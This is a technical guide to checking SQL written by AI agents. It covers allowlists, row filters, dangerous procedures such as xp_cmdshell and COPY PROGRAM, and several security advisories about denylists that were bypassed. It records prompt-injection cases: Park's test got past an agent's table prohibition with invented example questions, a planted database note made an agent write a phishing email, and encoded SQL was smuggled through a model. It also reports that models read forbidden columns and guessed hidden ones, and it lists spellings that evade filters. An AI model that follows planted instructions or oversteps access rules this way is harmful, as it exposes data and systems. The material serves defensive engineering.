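Expanding a star is risky if the checker's schema is out of date. If somebody adds a `card_number` column to `customers`, the checker still expands `SELECT * FROM customers` to the three old columns and allows the query, but the database returns all four. *sql-guardrail*, a Python library that checks model-written SQL against a policy file, can forbid `SELECT *`, which avoids the problem and barely restricts the agent. A checker for PostgreSQL also needs a rule for queries like `SELECT c FROM customers AS c`, which returns every column without using a star.

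An analyst may need the average salary without seeing any individual's salary, so a rule may need to allow a column in some parts of a query but not others. Miyamoto and colleagues give each column one of four settings: anywhere; only in conditions and joins; only inside COUNT, SUM or AVG; or nowhere. Their system enforces these settings as the model writes each word, so the model can't choose a forbidden column, and none of three open models broke a rule on any of three benchmarks. But on questions that the rules allowed, the largest of the three returned the right data 48.2% of the time on one benchmark and 18.2% on another. The method also needs access to the model's internal word scores, so the team couldn't use it with Claude. A static check could apply the same four settings to finished SQL from any model.

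SQLite, a small database that runs inside an application, can do the tracing for the checker. SQLite's *Compile-Time Authorization Callbacks* describes how a program can register a function that SQLite calls while it compiles a query, before running it. The function allows or denies each action, such as reading a particular column. SQLite has already resolved aliases and stars by then, so the program doesn't need its own schema.

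### System catalogues and views

Databases keep system catalogues, which are tables that list all the other tables and their columns. Attackers often read these first to find out what they can steal, according to PortSwigger's *Examining the database in SQL injection attacks*. An allowlist of tables blocks the catalogues automatically, while a denylist that names only `staff` leaves them open. The agent doesn't need the catalogues, because the program can describe the permitted tables in the prompt. Attackers also look up the database version, which in PostgreSQL comes from the function `version()`. Calling it reads no table, so the checker needs a separate list for functions.

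A view is a stored query that other queries can read as if it were a table. If somebody creates a view called `team_list` that selects everything from `staff`, the tree for `SELECT * FROM team_list` doesn't contain the word `staff`. An allowlist blocks the view until somebody adds it, and that person should read its definition first. A view that changes after its approval is harder to handle, but a checker can fetch the current definition from the database and trace it like a subquery.

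Views can also simplify the allowlist. A view with only the employees' names lets the agent answer questions about who works at the shop, so the `staff` table can stay off the list.

### Filtering rows for each customer

Suppose the shop now lets customers use the agent to ask about their orders. Every customer may read the `orders` table, but only their own rows. Customer 17's agent sends this:

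```
SELECT order_id, note FROM orders WHERE customer_id = 17
UNION
SELECT order_id, note FROM orders
```

Every column is on the allowlist, but the second branch returns everybody's orders. The checker needs a row filter, a condition that must accompany every use of the table. sql-guardrail requires the condition for each alias, so a query that reads `orders` twice needs it twice. It accepts the condition in a WHERE clause or an inner join. An outer join wouldn't be safe, because it can keep rows that fail its condition.

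The checker should accept the filter only if AND connects it to the rest of the WHERE clause. `WHERE customer_id = 17 OR year > 1900` contains the filter `customer_id = 17` but still returns every order.

The number 17 must come from the customer's login session. If the model supplies it, anyone who can get the model to treat them as customer 18 can read customer 18's orders. sql-guardrail's documentation gives the same warning.

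### Rewriting the query

Instead of refusing a query that lacks the filter, a program can add it. It finds every use of `orders` in the tree, puts a filtered subquery in its place, and turns the tree back into SQL. The second branch above becomes:

```
SELECT order_id, note
FROM (SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer_id = 17) AS orders
```

Rewriting the query works even when the model omits the filter, and an OR elsewhere in the query can't cancel the added filter. It requires extra processing, but a bigger drawback is that it can give wrong answers. If customer 17 asks what share of the shop's sales are theirs, the rewritten query returns 100%. Refusing the query would at least have signalled to the agent that it couldn't answer.

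Hiding column values raises the same problem. In *SQLite Database Authorization and Access Control with Python*, Leifer uses SQLite's hook to return an empty value in place of a user's password. The query runs and the password stays secret, but an agent that doesn't know about the substitution may report that the user has no password. Fei and colleagues note that hidden values of this kind are hard to debug.

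Rewriting also means the database runs SQL that neither the model nor a person wrote, so a bug in the code that turns the parsed tree back into SQL can change the result. sql-guardrail never rewrites a query, and according to its documentation, developers who change one after the check should check it again. Refusing the query with a clear reason seems the better default for an agent, since the model can add the filter and retry. Rewriting is more attractive for row filters that apply to every query, because the model would otherwise have to include the same condition each time.

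### Leaving the decision to a language model

A team could tell the model which tables to avoid instead of checking the sources in each query. *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part IV*, by Park, describes a 2025 test of such instructions by the security company Trend Micro. The agent, Pandora, answered questions about a sample database called Chinook, which stood in for the database of a business that holds both customers' own records and restricted data. The model used one prompt to classify the user's question, a second to turn it into SQL, and, after the program ran the SQL, a third to summarise the rows. The first two prompts prohibited access to restricted tables.

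Park posed as an ordinary user and got the agent to reveal the name of the employee table. A direct request for the employee records failed. Park then got past the prohibition by giving the agent invented example questions and answers which implied that the restricted tables held the user's own data. Park reports no success rate, so the test shows only that the attack can work. A table allowlist would have refused the resulting query whatever the user had told the model, because the employee table's name would still be in the SQL.

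Models also break access rules when nobody is attacking them. Fei and colleagues took three existing sets of database questions and added job roles, each with its own permitted columns. They told each model the rules and asked it to write SQL or refuse. GPT-5 broke the rules on 2.6% of questions in the easiest set, 10.5% in the second and 17.8% in the hardest. Most of the other models tested did worse, though models released since then may do better.

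Those figures overstate the leaks because they also count cases where the model should have refused but instead wrote a query on permitted columns. GPT-5-mini averaged about 194 violations per run on the second set, of which 69 involved a real forbidden column. The team then removed the forbidden columns from the prompt. DeepSeek's model used them about half as often, but GPT-5-mini's count rose to 144 because it guessed the names of columns it hadn't been shown. The SQL therefore still needs checking even when part of the schema is hidden.

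*Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) describes a second model that reviews the SQL before it runs. Miyamoto and colleagues tested this approach, using the same open model as writer and reviewer in each test. On one benchmark, forbidden uses of columns fell from 42.4% of questions to 27.0% for the worst model and from 4.8% to 1.4% for the best. The reviewer tended to miss the same violations as the writer, and it also rejected many good queries. The models were fairly small, so the numbers probably don't apply to the strongest ones. A parser can check for forbidden columns without a model, because it only has to compare names with a list.

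### What a source check misses

A query can reveal a forbidden column by using only permitted ones. Fei and colleagues give the example of a role that may read hourly wages and hours worked but not salaries. Multiplying wages by hours gives the salary, but the salary column never appears in the SQL. Their benchmark excludes such cases.

Averages can leak data too. If the rules allow `AVG(salary)` and a condition on the employee's name, a query can return one person's salary by averaging over that person alone. A checker could require each average to cover a minimum number of people, for example by requiring a HAVING clause. Someone could still subtract one permitted total from another, as in Wang and colleagues' tax example.

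In *SAFENLIDB*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied leaks that build up over a conversation in which each query looks harmless. They tested a rule-based analysis of SQL syntax on 932 samples from an earlier benchmark and gave it the correct SQL. It judged 37.1% of the samples correctly, which is worse than a coin toss. The 8-billion-parameter model they trained for the task reached 64.4%, so a language model isn't dependable yet either.

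A source check also can't detect where the data will go. In another of Park's tests, a customer service worker asked for a summary of a customer's purchases, and the row contained an instruction the customer had planted. The agent followed it and produced a phishing email to send to colleagues. The query read only data the worker was entitled to see. *Pwning Agentic AI Part I* describes a wider group of attacks in which planted text makes an agent misuse tools it has permission to use. If the shop's agent can read customers' email addresses and send messages, a planted instruction could make it send the whole list to an outsider, and the query that fetched the list would pass every rule in this section.

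## How are stored procedures and functions that reach files or the operating system found?

A source check compares the tables in a query with a list, but a query can read a file or start a program on the database server without naming any table. Some of the features that do this are separate commands, which a read-only statement allowlist refuses without a special rule. Others are functions that a query can call inside an ordinary SELECT, so the checker needs a list of function names to stop them.

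### Stored procedures and xp_cmdshell

A stored procedure is a program saved in the database under a name. The shop might have one called `tidy_orders`, which deletes old orders every January. An agent can run it with `EXECUTE tidy_orders`, and the parse tree for that call contains the name but no Delete node. So, as with a view, somebody has to read the procedure's definition before adding its name to an allowlist.

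Database permissions protect less when an agent calls a stored procedure. Microsoft's *EXECUTE (Transact-SQL)* explains that a procedure can run with the permissions of a user other than the caller. An agent whose account can't delete orders may still delete them by calling `tidy_orders` if that procedure runs as a user who can.

SQL Server comes with many procedures of its own, and the most notorious is `xp_cmdshell`. It opens a Windows command shell on the server, passes it a string to run, and returns the output as rows of text. In an example from Microsoft, the command lists the programs in the current folder:

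```
EXECUTE xp_cmdshell 'dir *.exe'
```

When a server administrator makes the call, Windows runs the command under the same account as SQL Server. Microsoft says this account often has more permissions than the command needs. For anyone else, SQL Server uses a proxy account, which is a Windows account that an administrator has set up for this purpose. If there is no proxy account, the call fails.

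`xp_cmdshell` is off by default. Once it is on, a caller needs CONTROL SERVER, a permission over the whole server, unless an administrator has granted access to this one procedure. In its page on the setting, Microsoft advises against using `xp_cmdshell` in new code and says anyone who must use it should turn it on only for as long as the task takes. Tenable's *2.15 Ensure 'xp_cmdshell' Server Configuration Option is set to '0'*, a security checklist entry, recommends disabling it because attackers commonly use it to read or write data on the server's operating system.

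The consultancy Straight Path SQL argues that turning the procedure off does little for security, and that administrators should instead find out who holds CONTROL SERVER. This is right for human users, because anyone with that permission can turn the procedure back on. Turning it off helps a bit more with an agent, because it stops calls made by mistake and forces an attacker to send at least one extra query to turn it back on, which a static check can look for.

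### Recognising the call

In a parse tree, the call is an Execute node:

```
Execute
├─ procedure: xp_cmdshell
└─ argument: String 'dir *.exe'
```

A checker for a read-only agent can stop there, since Execute isn't on its list of permitted statements. If the agent is allowed to run some procedures, the checker has to read the name, and SQL Server accepts the same call in several forms:

| Form of the call | What changes |
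|---|---|
| `EXEC xp_cmdshell 'dir *.exe'` | EXEC is short for EXECUTE |
| `xp_cmdshell 'dir *.exe'` | No keyword at all |
| `EXEC master..xp_cmdshell 'dir *.exe'` | The name of the database comes first |
| `EXEC [xp_cmdshell] 'dir *.exe'` | Brackets enclose the name |
| `EXEC @result = xp_cmdshell 'dir *.exe'` | A variable for the success code comes first |
| `EXEC @name 'dir *.exe'` | A variable holds the procedure's name |

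According to Microsoft, a stored procedure can be called without the EXEC keyword only if the call is the first statement in the batch. A scan for EXEC misses such a call. A parser whose grammar lacks this rule may report an error or produce an unexpected expression, but a statement allowlist rejects the query in both cases because the root of the parse tree isn't a Select.

A regex such as `EXEC\s+xp_cmdshell` catches only the first form. Searching for the procedure's name alone works better. MITRE's *Database Query String Analysis* describes a patent with a similar rule, which rejects any query containing the name. This search produces fewer false positives than a search for DROP, because text such as an order note rarely contains `xp_cmdshell`. It fails on the last form, where the name may be in an earlier statement or come from a table.

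sql-query-tagger's *Usage* shows a Python tool that reports `EXEC xp_cmdshell` as a danger specific to SQL Server. The tool gives each query a risk level, and its documentation advises developers to treat the score "as a signal, not a verdict". A program that refuses queries automatically needs a firmer rule than that.

A checker that works from the parse tree can split a procedure's name into its parts, remove any brackets or quotation marks, and compare the result with its list. For a denylist, it should compare only the last part, so that `master..xp_cmdshell` matches `xp_cmdshell`. For an allowlist, it should compare the full name, because an entry for the shop's own `tidy_orders` would otherwise also permit a procedure called `tidy_orders` in another database or on another server.

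### Turning the procedure on

An attacker who finds `xp_cmdshell` switched off may try to switch it on, which takes two statements:

```
EXECUTE sp_configure 'xp_cmdshell', 1
RECONFIGURE
```

Microsoft's full instructions start with another call to the same procedure, which makes the server's advanced options visible. The dangerous name is now inside a string, so literal stripping removes it, and a scan of the stripped copy finds only a call to `sp_configure` with an empty string. The checker's list therefore has to include `sp_configure` and `RECONFIGURE`. An agent that answers questions about orders has no reason to change the server's settings, so this rule should cause almost no false alarms.

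Limiting each query to one statement doesn't prevent the change. The setting applies to the whole server and persists between queries, so an agent could send the statements one at a time.

A program can't rely on undoing the damage afterwards either. Anthropic's PostgreSQL server rolled back its transaction after every query, but the same approach wouldn't reliably protect SQL Server. According to Microsoft's documentation on EXECUTE, extended stored procedures such as `xp_cmdshell` normally run outside the transaction, so a rollback doesn't reverse what they did.

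### Commands inside strings

Dynamic SQL is SQL that a program builds as a string and then runs, as in the earlier example `EXECUTE ('DROP TABLE orders')`. In the tree, the DROP is only a String node under an Execute node, so a search for Drop nodes finds nothing.

A checker can refuse any query that runs a string. In SQL Server, the string can appear in brackets after EXECUTE, which is easy to detect, or be passed to the procedure `sp_executesql`, so the rule has to name that procedure too. Microsoft explains that the server compiles and runs the string separately from the batch that contains the call. Drivers often use `sp_executesql` to send parameterised queries, but a static check doesn't interfere with these because it runs before the driver.

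Parsing the string as a query of its own is more permissive. The checker takes the text out of the quotation marks, turns each doubled apostrophe back into a single one, and applies all its rules to the result. It may have to do so more than once, because a string can contain another EXECUTE with another string. One of Microsoft's examples is:

```
EXECUTE ('EXECUTE (''SELECT * FROM sys.types'')')
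```

The first pass finds an Execute node inside the string, and the second finds a harmless Select.

This works only when the whole command is in the query. A checker can combine two fixed strings joined by a plus sign, but it can't determine what a variable will contain. In another of Microsoft's examples, a script reads the names of all the tables in a database and builds an `ALTER INDEX` command for each one. The commands don't exist until the script runs, so a static check can't read them. SQL Server can also send a string to a linked server, which is a connection to another database. If that database is Oracle, the checker needs Oracle's grammar for the string and SQL Server's for the rest of the query.

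The strictest response is to forbid EXECUTE, including calls to named procedures. This is the best choice for an agent that only reads, and it needs no extra rule because a statement allowlist already blocks EXECUTE. For an agent that needs a few procedures, the checker can permit those by name and reject EXECUTE when its target is a string or variable. Parsing the string again makes sense mainly for a tool that people use to run existing scripts, since an agent can send a query such as `SELECT * FROM sys.types` directly instead of wrapping it in EXECUTE.

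Banning EXECUTE doesn't stop every string from running as SQL. In SQL Server, a SELECT can call OPENQUERY, which sends a query string to a linked server. Other databases use different keywords, so a rule written for SQL Server must be changed to work on them. PostgreSQL's DO command runs a block of code written as a string, while its EXECUTE command runs a statement prepared earlier. MySQL's PREPARE command can take its statement from a string.

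Table permissions still apply to dynamic SQL. Microsoft says that anyone may use EXECUTE on a string, but the caller needs INSERT permission on any table the string inserts into.

### The same powers in other databases

Other database products have their own features for reaching files and programs. The third column shows whether a statement allowlist alone would stop each one.

| Feature | What it does | Form | Who may use it |
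|---|---|---|---|
| SQL Server: `xp_cmdshell` | Runs a Windows command | Procedure call | Holders of CONTROL SERVER, or users with a grant and a proxy account |
| SQL Server: OPENROWSET with BULK | Reads a file | Inside a SELECT | Holders of a permission for bulk operations |
| PostgreSQL: COPY with PROGRAM | Runs a program | Command | Superusers and members of `pg_execute_server_program` |
| PostgreSQL: COPY with a file name | Reads or writes a file | Command | Superusers and members of `pg_read_server_files` or `pg_write_server_files` |
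| PostgreSQL: `pg_read_file`, `pg_ls_dir` | Reads a file or lists a folder | Function in a SELECT | Superusers and users with EXECUTE permission on the function |
| MySQL: LOAD_FILE | Reads a file | Function in a SELECT | Holders of the FILE privilege |
| MySQL: INTO OUTFILE | Writes the result of a query to a file | Extra clause in a SELECT | Holders of the FILE privilege |
| SQLite: `load_extension` | Loads compiled code into the application | Function in a SELECT | Anyone, if the application has enabled it |
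| SQLite: ATTACH | Opens or creates another database file | Command | Anyone, unless the application forbids it |

SQLite has no user accounts, so access to the features in the last two rows depends on the program that embeds it. Loading extensions through SQL is off until the application enables it. ATTACH works by default, but the application can refuse it through the same authorisation function that reports which columns a query reads.

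PostgreSQL's COPY normally moves data between a table and a file. With PROGRAM, it passes the rows to a program or reads the program's output instead. The server runs the program under the operating system account that PostgreSQL uses (*COPY(7)*). Before version 11, only a superuser, an account exempt from nearly all permission checks, could run programs this way. Version 11 added three roles that let an administrator grant access to files or programs without making somebody a superuser (Paquier, 2018).

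People have argued for years about whether COPY with PROGRAM is itself a flaw. Somebody registered it as one in 2019, and Red Hat's *CVE-2019-9193* records the PostgreSQL project's objection that superusers have these rights by design. In late 2025 a programmer asked for a way to build PostgreSQL without the feature. The PostgreSQL developer Heikki Linnakangas replied that a superuser has many other ways to reach the shell, so "There is no security boundary there". Hackorum's *[PATCH] Add enable_copy_program GUC to control COPY PROGRAM* proposes an off switch like the one for `xp_cmdshell`. According to the proposal, the switch wouldn't be a complete defence, but automated attacks often try this feature first because it takes only one statement.

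Linnakangas is right about an attacker who has full control of a superuser account. A switch is easier to justify for an agent, because an attacker who works through planted text has only partial control over the agent's queries and may get few attempts. A static check that refuses COPY can have much the same effect today.

The checker's parser may not help find these procedures and functions. In May 2026, sha174n proposed a change to Apache Superset because Superset's read-only check had missed several PostgreSQL commands that sqlglot leaves in Command nodes, including COPY, CALL and EXECUTE. The proposal also covers functions that change something on the server without any INSERT, UPDATE or DELETE in the parse tree.

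The functions in the table are harder to stop than the commands. A query that calls `pg_read_file` is a valid SELECT, contains no forbidden keyword and reads no database table. calghar (2026), in *Fix*, a proposed change to Bytebase's MCP server, points out that a read-only transaction doesn't stop it either, because PostgreSQL controls these functions through permissions, not transaction type. A read-only transaction also allows `COPY TO`, which sends rows out of the database, because it changes no table.

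According to PostgreSQL's manual, its file functions can read only the database's own folder and the log folder, unless the caller is a superuser or belongs to `pg_read_server_files`. In pgsql-bugs' *pg_read_server_files doesn't let me use pg_ls_dir() or pg_read_file?*, a user expected that role to be enough but got a "permission denied" error, because the account also needed permission to execute the function. Another user, in PostgreSQL's *File-Access functions by default not executable by predefined role "pg_read_server_files"*, reported that execute permission alone gave access to any file the server could read, which contradicts the manual. Until this contradiction is resolved, an administrator should treat permission to execute one of these functions as access to every file the server can open.

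### How AWS's denylist failed

In September 2026, AWS published two bulletins about its MCP server for PostgreSQL. The server is read-only by default and enforces this with a denylist.

kakakakakku (2026), in *Aurora Postgres MCP Server はデフォルトで書き込みクエリや SQL インジェクションパターンを含んだクエリをブロックする*, a Japanese blog post from March, reproduces the list as it then stood. It had 20 forbidden keywords and phrases, such as INSERT, DROP and VACUUM, and 12 regexes for suspicious text. In the blogger's tests, the server refused an INSERT, an UPDATE, a DELETE, a DROP, an always-true condition and a call that makes the database pause.

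Two of the 12 regexes look for LOAD_FILE and INTO OUTFILE, which exist in MySQL but not in PostgreSQL. Neither list included COPY, PostgreSQL's command for files and programs. Somebody probably copied the patterns from a general collection of SQL injection signs, which would also explain the regex for UNION followed by SELECT.

The first bulletin, AWS's *CVE-2026-85787* (2026), appeared on 4 September. It says that the list of disallowed inputs was incomplete in every version before 1.1.7, so an attacker could change data despite the read-only mode. An attacker without an account could do this by putting SQL into content that an authorised user's agent would process.

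AWS doesn't say what was missing. A post from HOL with the same title, *CVE-2026-85787*, compares version 1.1.6 with 1.1.7 and finds these changes:

- The new version blocks `set_config`, a function that changes a database setting.
- It blocks the `dblink` functions, which open a connection from the database server to another machine.
- It blocks COPY with PROGRAM, even when the administrator has allowed writes.
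- It recognises function names in double quotation marks.

The first of these is a word-boundary error. The older version's regex blocked the word SET but missed `set_config`, because an underscore isn't a word boundary. Crunchy Data's *9.26. System Administration Functions* states that `set_config` does the same job as the SET command.

Using `set_config` to turn off `row_security` does not let an ordinary user see rows that PostgreSQL's rules hide from them, although HOL warns that an attacker could have defeated those rules this way. PostgreSQL instead returns an error for any query the rules would have filtered. But some applications store the current customer's number in a session setting and base their row filters on it, so changing that setting could expose another customer's rows.

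The second bulletin, on CVE-2026-87911, came five days later and covered COPY with PROGRAM, which AWS says an attacker could use to run operating system commands on the database server while the MCP server was in its default read-only mode. The attack was possible only if the team ran PostgreSQL on its own machines, the MCP server connected to it directly through PostgreSQL's network protocol, and the database role was a superuser or a member of `pg_execute_server_program`. Teams that used Amazon's managed database service, or a role with only SELECT permission, were not exposed.

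Version 1.1.7 fixes both flaws. According to HOL, it came out on 25 June, ten weeks before the first bulletin, so teams that update promptly already had the fix when the flaws became public. HOL also notes that the bulletin doesn't report any attacks.

AWS Labs' *Amazon Aurora Postgres MCP Server*, the server's documentation, now rightly calls the read-only mode "best-effort" and "not a security boundary", because no list can name every dangerous feature. AWS's *CVE-2026-85788* (2026), a bulletin about the company's MySQL server, gives the same warning. AWS has kept adding to the Postgres server's list, which now also covers SET, DO and functions that end other users' connections.

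calghar's proposal for Bytebase's server shows how easily a list falls short even when its author is looking for exactly these functions. The first version named 21 PostgreSQL functions, along with others for MySQL and SQL Server. An automated reviewer found gaps, and later that day calghar added four more PostgreSQL functions, three of which list the contents of folders, and SQL Server's OPENQUERY. The reviewer's comments also led to a fix for a false alarm. The rule for MySQL had matched any column called `load_file`, so calghar changed it to require an opening bracket after the name.

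### A function allowlist and its price

A function allowlist names the functions that a query may call and refuses the rest. The shop could start with these:

```
count, sum, avg, min, max
round, abs, coalesce
lower, upper, trim, replace
date_trunc, extract
```

This list would have blocked `set_config`, `dblink` and `pg_read_file` before anyone knew they were dangerous. It also blocks any function the next version of PostgreSQL adds. Together with the statement allowlist, which blocks COPY, it covers every row of the feature table except INTO OUTFILE, which the rule against INTO clauses covers.

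An allowlist also fails if the checker doesn't apply it to every function call. Postgres MCP Pro, another MCP server for PostgreSQL, has a restricted mode that combines an allowlist with read-only transactions, according to Forkast. OSV's *CVE-2026-85620* (2026) reports that this mode could be made to read files on the server, and rates the flaw 9.2 out of 10. The parser uses more than one type of node for function calls, and the checker compared names with the allowlist for one type but let another through. The advisory lists 0.3.0 as the last affected version and doesn't name a fixed version, so a team that uses this server should make sure that its database role can't execute the file functions.

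The error was in the search of the tree and not in the list. A checker can avoid it by keeping an allowlist for node types as well:

```
for each node in the tree:
    if type(node) is not a permitted type:     refuse
    if node names a function
       and the name is not permitted:          refuse
```

If the programmer forgets a type of node, this version causes a false alarm instead of a miss. The checker should treat a function's name as carefully as a procedure's, because anyone with permission to create functions could make one called `lower` in their own schema. For PostgreSQL, it should accept a name with a schema in front only if the schema is `pg_catalog`, which holds the built-in functions.

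The drawback is that the checker also rejects harmless functions until somebody adds them to the list. When an analyst asks for the median order, the agent might use PostgreSQL's `percentile_cont`, which isn't on the shop's list. The agent can try again with permitted functions, by numbering the orders from smallest to largest and taking the middle one, but that query is longer and easier to get wrong. The analyst can then end up with an incorrect median, which is harder to notice than an error message. The problem is worse for a team that uses an extension such as PostGIS, which adds hundreds of functions for working with maps.

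Most of this work comes at the start. A team can run the checker over a few months of past queries, without blocking anything, and review each function it would have refused. In PostgreSQL, functions that change something should have the label "volatile", so the ones without it are a reasonable set to review first. They still need review because some of them read whole tables named in a text argument, and a source check wouldn't find those tables in the tree.

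## Why are the text scan and the parser needed together?

The table compares four checks on ten queries for an agent that is only allowed to read data. The raw scan searches the whole text for the words INSERT, UPDATE, DELETE, DROP, TRUNCATE, ALTER and GRANT, ignoring case and matching only whole words. The stripped scan runs the same search after literal stripping. The type check parses the text and allows it if the root of every statement is a SELECT or a combination of SELECTs. The full check also requires a single statement, visits every node below the root, and compares each table, column and function with an allowlist. The fifth query is in SQL Server's dialect, and the others are in PostgreSQL's.

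| Query | Harmful? | Raw scan | Stripped scan | Type check | Full check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. `DROP TABLE orders` | Yes | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| 2. `SELECT order_id FROM orders WHERE note = 'DROP off at desk'` | No | False alarm | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| 3. `SELECT note AS update FROM orders` | No | False alarm | False alarm | Allows | Allows |
| 4. `SELECT name FROM customers; DROP TABLE orders` | Yes | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
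| 5. `EXECUTE ('DROP TABLE orders')` | Yes | Refuses | Miss | Refuses | Refuses |
| 6. A SELECT with a DELETE in its WITH clause | Yes | Refuses | Refuses | Miss | Refuses |
| 7. `SELECT * INTO customers_copy FROM customers` | Yes | Miss | Miss | Miss | Refuses |
| 8. Customers UNION staff | Yes | Miss | Miss | Miss | Refuses |
| 9. A SELECT that calls `pg_read_file` | Yes | Miss | Miss | Miss | Refuses |
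| 10. A median calculated with `percentile_cont` | No | Allows | Allows | Allows | False alarm |

The raw scan blocks every query that contains a listed word, including two harmless ones, and misses the three harmful queries that contain none. Stripping removes the false alarm about the parcel but also hides the DROP inside EXECUTE. The type check raises no false alarms but misses four harmful queries because each has a read at its root.

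The stripped scan and the type check together still miss queries 7, 8 and 9, even when a team rejects every query that fails either one. The full check catches all seven harmful queries, but it also rejects the median query until somebody adds `percentile_cont` to the list.

### Langroid's three flaws

Langroid, a Python framework for building applications on language models, used both a text scan and a parser in 2026. Its SQLChatAgent component, which turns a user's question into SQL and runs it, had no static check before version 0.63.0.

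NVD's *CVE-2026-25879 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's database of security flaws, reports that, as a result, anyone who could influence the agent's input could run commands on the database server if the agent's database role had permission to run programs or reach files. The influence could be indirect, through data the agent read back.

In the demonstration in GitLab's *CVE-2026-25879* (2026), the user sent the model encoded SQL and said that decoding it was part of a test. A filter searching the message for SQL would have found none, but a static check examines the query after the model has decoded it. The demonstration also connected as PostgreSQL's default superuser, which no agent should do.

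Version 0.63.0, released on 27 May, added two checks. The first searched the query's raw text for 17 patterns, including COPY with PROGRAM, `xp_cmdshell`, `load_file` and several PostgreSQL file functions. The second parsed the query with sqlglot and, by default, accepted only SELECT statements. Teams that trusted their users could switch the protection off.

OSV's *GHSA-pmch-g965-grmr* (2026), published on 2 July, reported the second flaw, CVE-2026-50180. The list of patterns included `pg_read_binary_file` and `pg_ls_dir` but not `pg_read_file`, which returns a file as text. It did include `pg_read_server_files`, the name of a PostgreSQL role, so somebody may have mistaken the role for the function. The list also lacked six related functions that give details of files, list folders or report where the server keeps its log.

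The parser check accepted any SELECT, whatever functions it called, so a SELECT that called an unlisted function passed both the text scan and the parser check. The researcher who found the flaw ran five such calls through the shipped check, which allowed all five. One of them returned the contents of a test file from a temporary PostgreSQL server.

The same advisory gives an example of a command that the text scan could miss but the parser check would catch. Langroid's pattern for SQLite's ATTACH command required the word DATABASE, which is optional, so the scan missed commands that left it out. The parser check would still refuse them because ATTACH isn't a SELECT, unless a team had added ATTACH to the permitted types.

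The researcher suggested two repairs and said that either would be enough:

1. Replace the separate PostgreSQL names with one pattern for the whole family, which matches any function whose name begins with `pg_read`, `pg_stat`, `pg_ls` or `pg_current_logfile`.
2. Visit every function call in the tree and compare its name with a list of forbidden beginnings.

According to the advisory, the pattern was simpler to review. The tree would handle comments, spaces and changes of case better, but it would need more maintenance for each dialect. Langroid chose the pattern, and version 0.64.0 fixed the second flaw.

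A third advisory, GitLab's *CVE-2026-54760* (2026), came four days after the second. The new pattern expected only spaces between the function's name and the opening bracket. PostgreSQL also accepts a function name in double quotation marks, or with a comment before the bracket. sqlglot correctly parsed these queries as SELECTs, and PostgreSQL ran the same file function as before. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2577* (2026), the tester confirmed this on PostgreSQL 16, where the check refused the ordinary spelling and allowed three others.

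Literal stripping would have solved half the problem. It replaces the comment with a space, which lets the pattern match again. But the five-state pass keeps quoted names in the copy, so the closing quotation mark still separates the name from the bracket. The advisory also lists schema names placed in front of the function as a cause, but a schema name alone doesn't separate the function's name from the bracket. The one test with a schema name also had quotation marks around the function's name.

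The severity of the third flaw is debatable. The report rates it high but "not Critical", to match the published rating of the second flaw. NVD's *CVE-2026-54760 Detail* lists a GitHub score of 9.3 out of 10, and GitLab gives 9.8, both critical.

The advisory's text also pairs the second flaw's GitHub identifier, GHSA-pmch-g965-grmr, with the first flaw's CVE number. OSV and GitLab's *CVE-2026-50180* (2026) both give the correct number as CVE-2026-50180. The mix-up could lead a team to conclude that version 0.63.0, which fixed the first flaw, also fixed the second.

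| Langroid version | Static check | What got through |
|---|---|---|
| Before 0.63.0 | None | Any SQL that the database role could run |
| 0.63.0 | 17 text patterns and a SELECT-only type check | File functions missing from the patterns |
| 0.64.0 and 0.65.0 | Patterns for whole families of functions and the same type check | The same functions, written differently |
| 0.65.1 | Patterns, type check and a search of the tree for function names | No published flaw in these records |

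### Comparing names instead of spellings

The security company Miggo describes the fix in version 0.65.1. The program still runs the text patterns first. It then parses the query, converts the different spellings of each called function's name to one standard form, and compares the result with a list of forbidden names and prefixes.

These calls all run PostgreSQL's function for converting text to lower case:

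| Written in the query | Normalised name |
|---|---|
| `LOWER(name)` | `lower` |
| `"lower"(name)` | `lower` |
| `lower/* small letters */(name)` | `lower` |
| `pg_catalog.lower(name)` | `lower` |

An example in SQLGlot's documentation shows that the parser's tree stores a name separately from whether it was in quotation marks, so the checker only has to convert the name to lower case and remove the schema.

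A denylist can safely ignore a name's schema and case, because the worst result is a false alarm. For an allowlist, the checker should limit the schema to `pg_catalog`. It should also fold the case of unquoted names only, because PostgreSQL treats `"Lower"` as a different name from `lower`.

Before version 0.65.1, Langroid's patterns matched the spelling of a function's name, and its parser checked only the type of statement containing it, so neither pass established which function PostgreSQL would run. Using both passes is better than using one only if at least one of them checks normalised function names. Langroid's new check does, but it is still a denylist, so it catches only the dangerous functions that somebody has listed.

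### When the checker and the database read a query differently

sqlglot parsed the Langroid queries correctly, and the program simply didn't use all of the tree. In a parser mismatch, the checker and the database read the same text differently, so even a careful search of the tree examines the wrong query.

Suppose the shop lets its agent count the staff and read their names but not their password hashes. Its database is PostgreSQL, but somebody has set the checker's parser to MySQL. The agent sends:

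```
SELECT "password_hash" FROM staff
```

By default, MySQL treats text in double quotation marks as a string, so a checker using the MySQL dialect finds that the query returns the same word for each employee and reads no column. PostgreSQL treats the quoted text as a column name and returns every hash. Setting the checker to the database's dialect fixes this.

The SQLGlot documentation advises developers to pass the dialect whenever they know it. Without one, the parser uses a general grammar designed as a superset of all the dialects it supports. Double quotation marks mean different things in different dialects, and a general grammar can apply only one of those meanings.

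The documentation also describes sqlglot as "a transpiler, not a validator", meaning that it was built to translate between dialects and may accept SQL that a real database would reject. Accepting invalid SQL does little harm by itself, because the database returns an error, but text that sqlglot and the database both accept and interpret differently is dangerous.

Choosing the right dialect isn't always enough, because parsers have bugs. *Spinner* (2021), a paper on randomising parts of the commands a program sends so that injected ones fail, describes attacks that exploited flaws in how 11 popular SQL parsers handled dialect features, subqueries and strings. In two of the parsers, moz-sqlparser and sqlparse, a string bug could make injected SQL look like part of a string, so a checker would have treated code as data.

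The paper's conclusion that relying on a parser is an insecure design is too strong for a current static check, because the paper was arguing for a rival method and the bugs are at least five years old. Its point about strings still applies, since literal stripping and a parser can make the same mistake. If a checker uses one library's tokens for both, both results come from the same reading of the text.

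Web application firewalls, which inspect web requests before a website processes them, have the same weakness. In *WAFFLED*, Akhavani, Kallus and Bratus (2025) generated many varied requests to find ones that a firewall and a website would parse differently. More than 90% of the websites they studied accepted two formats for form data interchangeably, which gives an attacker a second way to write the same request. Their remedy rewrites each request in a standard form, or blocks it, before it reaches the website. It handled every bypass in the paper, all of which the researchers had found themselves.

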